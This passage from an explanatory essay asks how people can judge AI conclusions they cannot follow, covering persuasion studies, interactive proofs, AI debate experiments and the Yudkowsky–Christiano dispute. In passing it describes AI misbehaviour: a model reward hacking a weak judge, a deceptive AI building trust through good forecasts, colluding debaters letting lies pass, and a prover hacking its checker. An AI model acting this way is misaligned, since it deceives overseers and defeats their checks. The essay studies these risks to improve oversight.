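Forty-three debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Unlike the grandmasters, they gained little measurable skill. Their next attempts were only 1 point more persuasive, which could easily have been chance. The reason was probably speed. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers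 restricted the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The debaters may have understood what the AI was doing but been unable to type fast enough to do it themselves.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the number of factual claims it made, about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 when restricted. People's feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. They could hardly tell which partners had made things up. The correlation between a partner's share of false claims and people's suspicion that it had lied was 0.05.

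These were members of the public discussing politics. Specialists studying a proof in their own field would probably catch more false claims. But if an explanation depended on hundreds of unfamiliar steps, they would have to take many claims on trust, and their sense of having learned something might be no more reliable than the public's.

Tao proposes that mathematicians should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. This would catch authors who have only a machine's certificate, but a good speaker might memorise the talk. A better test is to take the machine away and ask the expert to solve problems that the explanation did not cover.

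For example, suppose you multiply a linear factor by a cubic instead of a quadratic. If the product has four different roots, four inputs share that output, because any of the four linear factors could be the one kept separate. If you multiply two quadratics and their order counts, the number is six, because there are six ways to choose which two linear factors form the first quadratic. A reader who followed the multiplication idea can work out these numbers, but a reader who was only convinced that the Jacobian conjecture is false cannot.

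The test works best with several problems, because an expert can guess one answer, and some time after the lesson, because an expert can copy a method that is still fresh. Researchers should also compare these experts with others who did not have the lesson. An expert who fails may only need more practice, so one failure would not show that teaching cannot close the gap.

### Scientists who only interpret

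Ted Chiang's short story *The Evolution of Human Science*, which *Nature* published in 2000 under another title, imagines what happens if teaching fails. It is written as an editorial in a scientific journal. People have created "metahumans", who share their discoveries directly from brain to brain. The metahumans' findings also appear in human language, but the translations puzzle even the most brilliant human scientists. Human scientists have stopped doing original research and instead interpret the translations, take apart metahuman inventions to see how they work, and study metahuman laboratories from a distance.

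The gap in the story is partly biological, because only someone who had gene therapy as an embryo can join the exchange. No ordinary adult can learn to take part. That barrier is closer to premise 5 than to premise 4, and it goes beyond the case of a machine that learns as people do. The story doesn't settle whether the translations are merely bad or no translation could work.

Human scientists could end up in much the same position as Chiang's, even without a biological barrier, if machines kept producing results and nobody had them explain those results. Chiang's scientists can study only translations and finished devices, whereas mathematicians in 2026 can ask an AI why a step works and ask again if the answer doesn't help. How much explanation they get will depend partly on what AI companies pay for. Tao notes that the industry's incentives favour achievements it can measure and advertise,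 and a newly solved problem is easier to advertise than a clear explanation of an old result.

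## Judging a conclusion that no expert can follow

Suppose a machine reaches an important conclusion, and nobody can teach it to the experts before they have to act. They may still be able to check whether it is right, in which case they can use it now and understand it later. Otherwise, they must either trust the machine or do without its help, and if the decision is large enough, misplaced trust could be catastrophic.

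### Checking and finding

A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but you can check a completed one in a minute or two. You confirm that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9, and you don't need to know how the solver did it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* uses sudoku as an example of a task that is much easier to verify than to solve.

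*Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of splitting a number into its prime factors. If you try to divide 8,051 by each prime in order, you need 23 divisions to find that 83 is a factor. If someone tells you that the factors are 83 and 97, you can check with one multiplication. When the factors have 1,000 digits each, a computer can check them in a fraction of a second, but finding them is practically impossible.

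In both examples, the solver has something to show. Checking that something does not exist can be much harder. A completed grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but there may be no comparably short proof that a very large sudoku has none. Many safety claims are also claims that something does not exist, such as that a drug has no serious side effects or that a plan has no hidden flaw.

### Becoming convinced without learning why

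Asking questions can help with such claims. In the 1980s the computer scientists Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way to prove that two networks are different. A network is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and two networks count as the same if renaming the points of one gives the other. You can prove that they are the same by showing the renaming, but to prove directly that they are different, you would have to rule out every renaming, and a network of 30 points has more than 10³² of them.

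For a small example, take six points joined in a single ring and six points joined as two separate triangles. A prover claims that these networks are different, and a checker tests the claim:

1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks.
2. She renames its points at random and shows the prover the scrambled result.
3. The prover says which network she started from.
4. They repeat this with a new coin toss and a new scrambling each time.

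If the networks are different, a capable prover will always answer correctly. If they are the same, a scrambled copy of one looks like a scrambled copy of the other, so even the cleverest prover can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

With six points the checker could see the difference between the networks for herself, but the test would still work with thousands of points, even if she had no idea what the difference was. She would learn only that the prover could answer her questions, and not why the networks differ, because she already knew each right answer from her own coin toss. She also couldn't convince a colleague by showing him the record of the test, since she and the prover could have agreed on the answers beforehand.

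The test also depends on keeping the coin toss secret. A prover that could break into the checker's computer would pass every time.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on other researchers' work, proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the set of yes-or-no questions that a prover can settle for a checker through a conversation like this one, even if the checker has little time and doesn't trust the prover. PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE includes the question of who wins a game like Go, on a board of any size, if the rules limit the number of moves.

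The theorem therefore extends the idea far beyond networks. In outline, the prover turns its claim into statements about polynomials, and the checker tests them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 10 or less agree at no more than 10 points, so if the checker picks a whole number from 1 to a million at random, a false polynomial has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing.

However, the prover may need enormous computing power, and the question has to be mathematically exact. Nobody knows how to state "this policy will do more good than harm" in that form.

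### Debate between AI systems

For questions in ordinary language, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a second AI system to help a human judge the answer. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and the human decides which system gave the most useful true information. Training rewards each system only for winning. The systems may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The proposal depends on the claim that, in such a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

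Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. In a small version, Alice says there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. Under the rules, she must say how many are in each half of the range, and she claims four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob accepts the first number and challenges the second. Alice splits that range again, claiming one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob challenges the second claim, so she claims one from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16. Bob again challenges the second. Alice then has to say that 15 or 16 is prime, and the judge can see that neither is.

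The judge only checked that Alice's numbers added up and then looked at the last pair, without ever counting the primes. With a million numbers, the debaters would need about 20 splits to reach a single number. If Alice had told the truth, Bob could not have won by challenging any of her answers.

Irving and colleagues prove that if both sides play perfectly, debate can settle any question in PSPACE for a judge with limited time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little the judge has to read. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of a calculation, and the other, Bob, points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads only Bob's choice and three values from Alice's work. For a calculation with about a million simple logical steps, Bob's choice takes 20 bits (yes-or-no symbols) and the three values take one bit each, so the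 judge reads 23 bits in total.

It is less clear that this works with human judges and ordinary arguments. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. The debaters narrow their disagreement to one inference. If they agree that a certain functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are both unique, the judge can conclude that the first functor is unique too, without knowing what these words mean. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and ask whether people are good at checking statements that contain words they don't understand.

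They also worry that people may not give up a false belief, however good the argument against it. Some reasoning may depend on concepts that the judge lacks and that no one can reduce to mechanical steps. In that case, the best outcome is for the debaters to admit that the judge can't settle the question.

### How well human judges do

To test debate, researchers need questions whose answers they know but the judges don't. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered hard questions about a passage they could not read. They were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate between two people who had read it, and 74 per cent of the time after "consultancy", in which they talked to one adviser who had an even chance of arguing for the wrong answer.

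*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that AI judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants, who argue without an opponent, were more persuasive. Having an opponent can therefore make persuasive skill useful to the judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many had strong opinions. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 per cent, and consultancy lowered it by 1.3 per cent.

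*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment. Its 507 participants answered questions about ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, and about half began with a mistaken view of the subject.

| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
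| --- | --- | --- |
| One AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate between two AIs | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped, but 57.6 per cent accuracy is far too low to rely on for an important decision, since tossing a coin would give 50 per cent. The vote did better, although Carro and colleagues calculated it afterwards from individual answers rather than having the judges vote together. People who were at least 85 per cent confident after the debate were right three times out of four, but they gave only 28 per cent of the answers.

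AI judges did not reliably benefit. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a drop that may be due to chance.

Consultancy is also easy to beat, because the consultant often has to argue for the wrong answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) compared assisted judges with people who could ask a good model for its answer. The assisted judges did no better overall, and the researchers knew of no published test in which human judges had gained such an advantage with a leading model.

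Debate may be more useful for training AI systems than for advising people. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate and raised the model's best score from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent. The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words because, in early trials without a limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length.

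A judge's weaknesses may matter as much as the truth of the arguments. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether deliberate rhetorical strategies give one side an advantage with human judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which debate did better than three other ways of supervising a stronger system, but all four became less effective as the gap in ability grew. In all these experiments, someone already knew the right answer, so none tested a conclusion that no expert could follow.

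### Kinds of check in different fields

Outside debate, the best available check depends on the field.

| Field | Best check before wide use | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | A proof checker such as Lean | A formal statement that doesn't mean what people intended |
| Engineering | Tests of parts and prototypes | Conditions that nobody thought to test |
| Medicine | Randomised trials | Rare or delayed side effects |
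| Large irreversible policies | Models and small trials, or nothing | Effects that appear only at full scale |

Doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but John Vane didn't explain how it relieves pain until 1971. A trial could test a drug proposed by an AI even if no one could follow the reasoning behind it.

Trials can miss rare harms, though. Suppose 3,000 people take a drug and none has a certain bad reaction. The reaction could still affect 1 person in 1,000, because a trial of that size would have a 5 per cent chance of seeing no cases. If 100 million people then took the drug, 100,000 of them would be harmed at that rate.

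Engineering tests can also miss important effects they weren't designed to measure. An engineer in the 1930s could use a thermometer to test whether a refrigerator cooled, but not whether the chlorofluorocarbons inside it would damage the ozone layer. Chemists first warned of this damage in 1974.

Some policies may have no adequate check. Suppose an AI designs a gene drive to wipe out the mosquitoes that spread malaria in Africa. A gene drive passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring, instead of the usual half or so, so it can spread through a wild population even if it makes females sterile. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, most of them young children. The AI says that losing these mosquitoes will do no serious harm to other species or to farming, but its argument relies on a model of African ecosystems that no ecologist can follow.

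Scientists could check parts of this advice. They could release the altered mosquitoes in large cages to see whether the population collapses, and try to breed them with related species to see whether the gene spreads. A trial on a remote island would show some of the effects on birds, fish and plants over a few years. But no trial could show what would happen across a continent over 30 years, and once the gene had spread, nobody could reverse it.

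The scientists could also ask the AI for 200 shorter-term forecasts about ecosystems and see how many came true. A good record would be evidence that its model works, though mostly for similar questions over similar periods. It would be weaker evidence of honesty, since a deceptive AI could give good forecasts until people trusted it with something important.

### Can people check the plans that matter most?

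Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that people could not check an AI's most important plans before using them. In *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he considers plans powerful enough to protect the world from other dangerous AI systems. He argues that if we could not have made such a plan ourselves, it must use facts about the world that we don't know, so we can't work out everything it would do from our own knowledge.

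Yudkowsky compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the correct design for an air conditioner. They would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics they have never heard of. But if someone built the machine, they could feel the cold air. The example shows that people can fail to follow a design in advance, but it does not show that they can never test it. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest when the only full test of a plan is to carry it out.

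Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, replied in June 2022 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees that powerful AI could permanently take control away from people, but thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong about checking and clearly overconfident. He writes that in research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He also doubts that safety depends on one decisive act, because AI systems could contribute many smaller pieces of research, which people could assess as they went.

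*Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of difficult work in a short time, and that people are too slow and too few to do it all. If AI systems do the work instead, someone will need to tell good safety research from bad, even when no expert can follow it.

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, thinks the general rule that solutions are easier to check than to find is misleading. He argues that people generalize from problems like sudoku, which happen to have solutions that are easy to check. His counterexample is that writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. He also points out that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review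 a paper if missing an error meant death.

One reply is that a checker can reject a program and ask for a simpler one if it isn't obvious that the program will stop. Another is that a hidden flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. You may never find the weakness in a piece of software, but if another AI describes it, you can test the claim by attacking the software. Debate relies on this, but confirming flaws one at a time does not show that there are none left.

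The harm from a missed flaw depends on the task. Suppose reviewers catch 90 per cent of faulty work. If an AI produces 1,000 pieces of research and 100 are faulty, ten will get through, and later researchers may find some of them. If it produces one irreversible plan and the plan is faulty, the reviewers have a 10 per cent chance of missing the fault, and nobody can correct it later. Christiano's position is therefore more convincing for the research, while Yudkowsky's is more convincing for the plan.

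Asking for a simpler plan works only if one exists that is nearly as good and that people can check. Yudkowsky expects no such plan to exist for the most important purposes, while Christiano thinks smaller steps may be enough. Yudkowsky also expects sufficiently advanced AI systems to make deals with one another. If they do, a debater might let its opponent's lie pass, and a second AI would not help.

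### Ants and anteater farms

Some options may be so unfamiliar that people could not ask the right questions about them. Nobody can give an example of an option that no human could imagine, so *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, by the computer scientist Conitzer, presents short fictional memoirs by people who serve ants and try to do what the ants want.

In one, the people get satisfaction from killing anteaters to protect the ants. They build enormous anteater farms, then release the animals next to ant colonies so that they have anteaters to spear. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before the people kill it. The ants would surely object if they understood, but they cannot, because they have no concept of a farm.

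In another memoir, people may only give the ants information. They can tell the ants where food is but cannot explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills many ants. In a third, people may act only in ways that the ants would recognise. They can steer an infected ant away from its colony but may not use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. So the ants lose both when they allow everything and when they allow only what they understand.

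Conitzer admits that the ant analogy may not fit. Ants could never learn what a fungus is, but with a lot of time and help, people might understand a superintelligent AI's options and could then take a useful part in decisions. He doubts that we can be confident of this. The analogy is probably too pessimistic for a machine that learns as people do, because the gap between people and such a machine would exist in practice but not in principle. But people with only a week to decide might have to choose much as the ants do.

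### Accepting, refusing or delaying

If people follow the AI's advice to release the mosquitoes and it is right, they save about 600,000 lives a year. If it is wrong, they may cause irreversible harm. Refusing avoids that risk, but the deaths from malaria continue. People may overlook those deaths because refusing leaves things as they are, whereas they would blame the release for any harm that followed it.

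Waiting five years would also mean about three million deaths that the gene drive could have prevented. Suppose, for illustration, that the worst outcome of releasing it is a collapse in farming that kills 300 million people. Three million is 1 per cent of 300 million, so the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of the collapse by more than one percentage point. It could do this if scientists used the time to run the island trial and have rival AI systems look for flaws, and cancelled the release over any serious problem they found. If they just waited, the three million people would still die and the chance of a collapse would be no lower.

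Irving and colleagues suggest that people may not want answers that no one can explain, and that waiting for AI systems that can explain themselves would preserve most of the value if the delay is acceptable. Waiting is more useful when the gap is only practical, because ecologists could spend the five years learning the AI's model. If the gap were one of principle, waiting would help them only by allowing further tests. In a fast-moving epidemic, there would be little time to wait even if the gap were practical, since a month's delay might lead to almost as many deaths as refusing to act on the AI's conclusion.

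Sometimes people can ask for a different plan. The AI might design a gene drive that dies out after a few generations, so that scientists could try it in one region before using it elsewhere. This would probably save fewer lives at first, but people could learn from a mistake and stop.

### The value of human interpreters

Whichever option people choose, they will need someone to explain as much of the advice as anyone can understand. The economist Filipe Campante argues that experts who can do this will become more valuable, even as AI overtakes them. He and his colleagues ran an experiment with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Some readers had to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones, while a control group looked only at real photographs and said where each was from.

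The readers who had seen the fakes trusted the news less, including their own newspaper. Yet they visited its site more often and were more likely to keep their subscriptions. Campante thinks this happened because the newspaper had become worse in absolute terms but better compared with having no help. He thinks the same could happen to mathematicians, who may struggle with an AI's proof but still understand far more of it than anyone else. If people need to know only whether something works, he expects experts to spend more time testing it.

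An ecologist may not be able to check an AI's model of a continent the way a newspaper can trace a photograph to its source. She might still notice that the model leaves out a species, or design a trial that the AI didn't suggest. Her help would be worth less if she understood so little of the model that she could only repeat what the AI told her, especially if the public took her word as an independent check.
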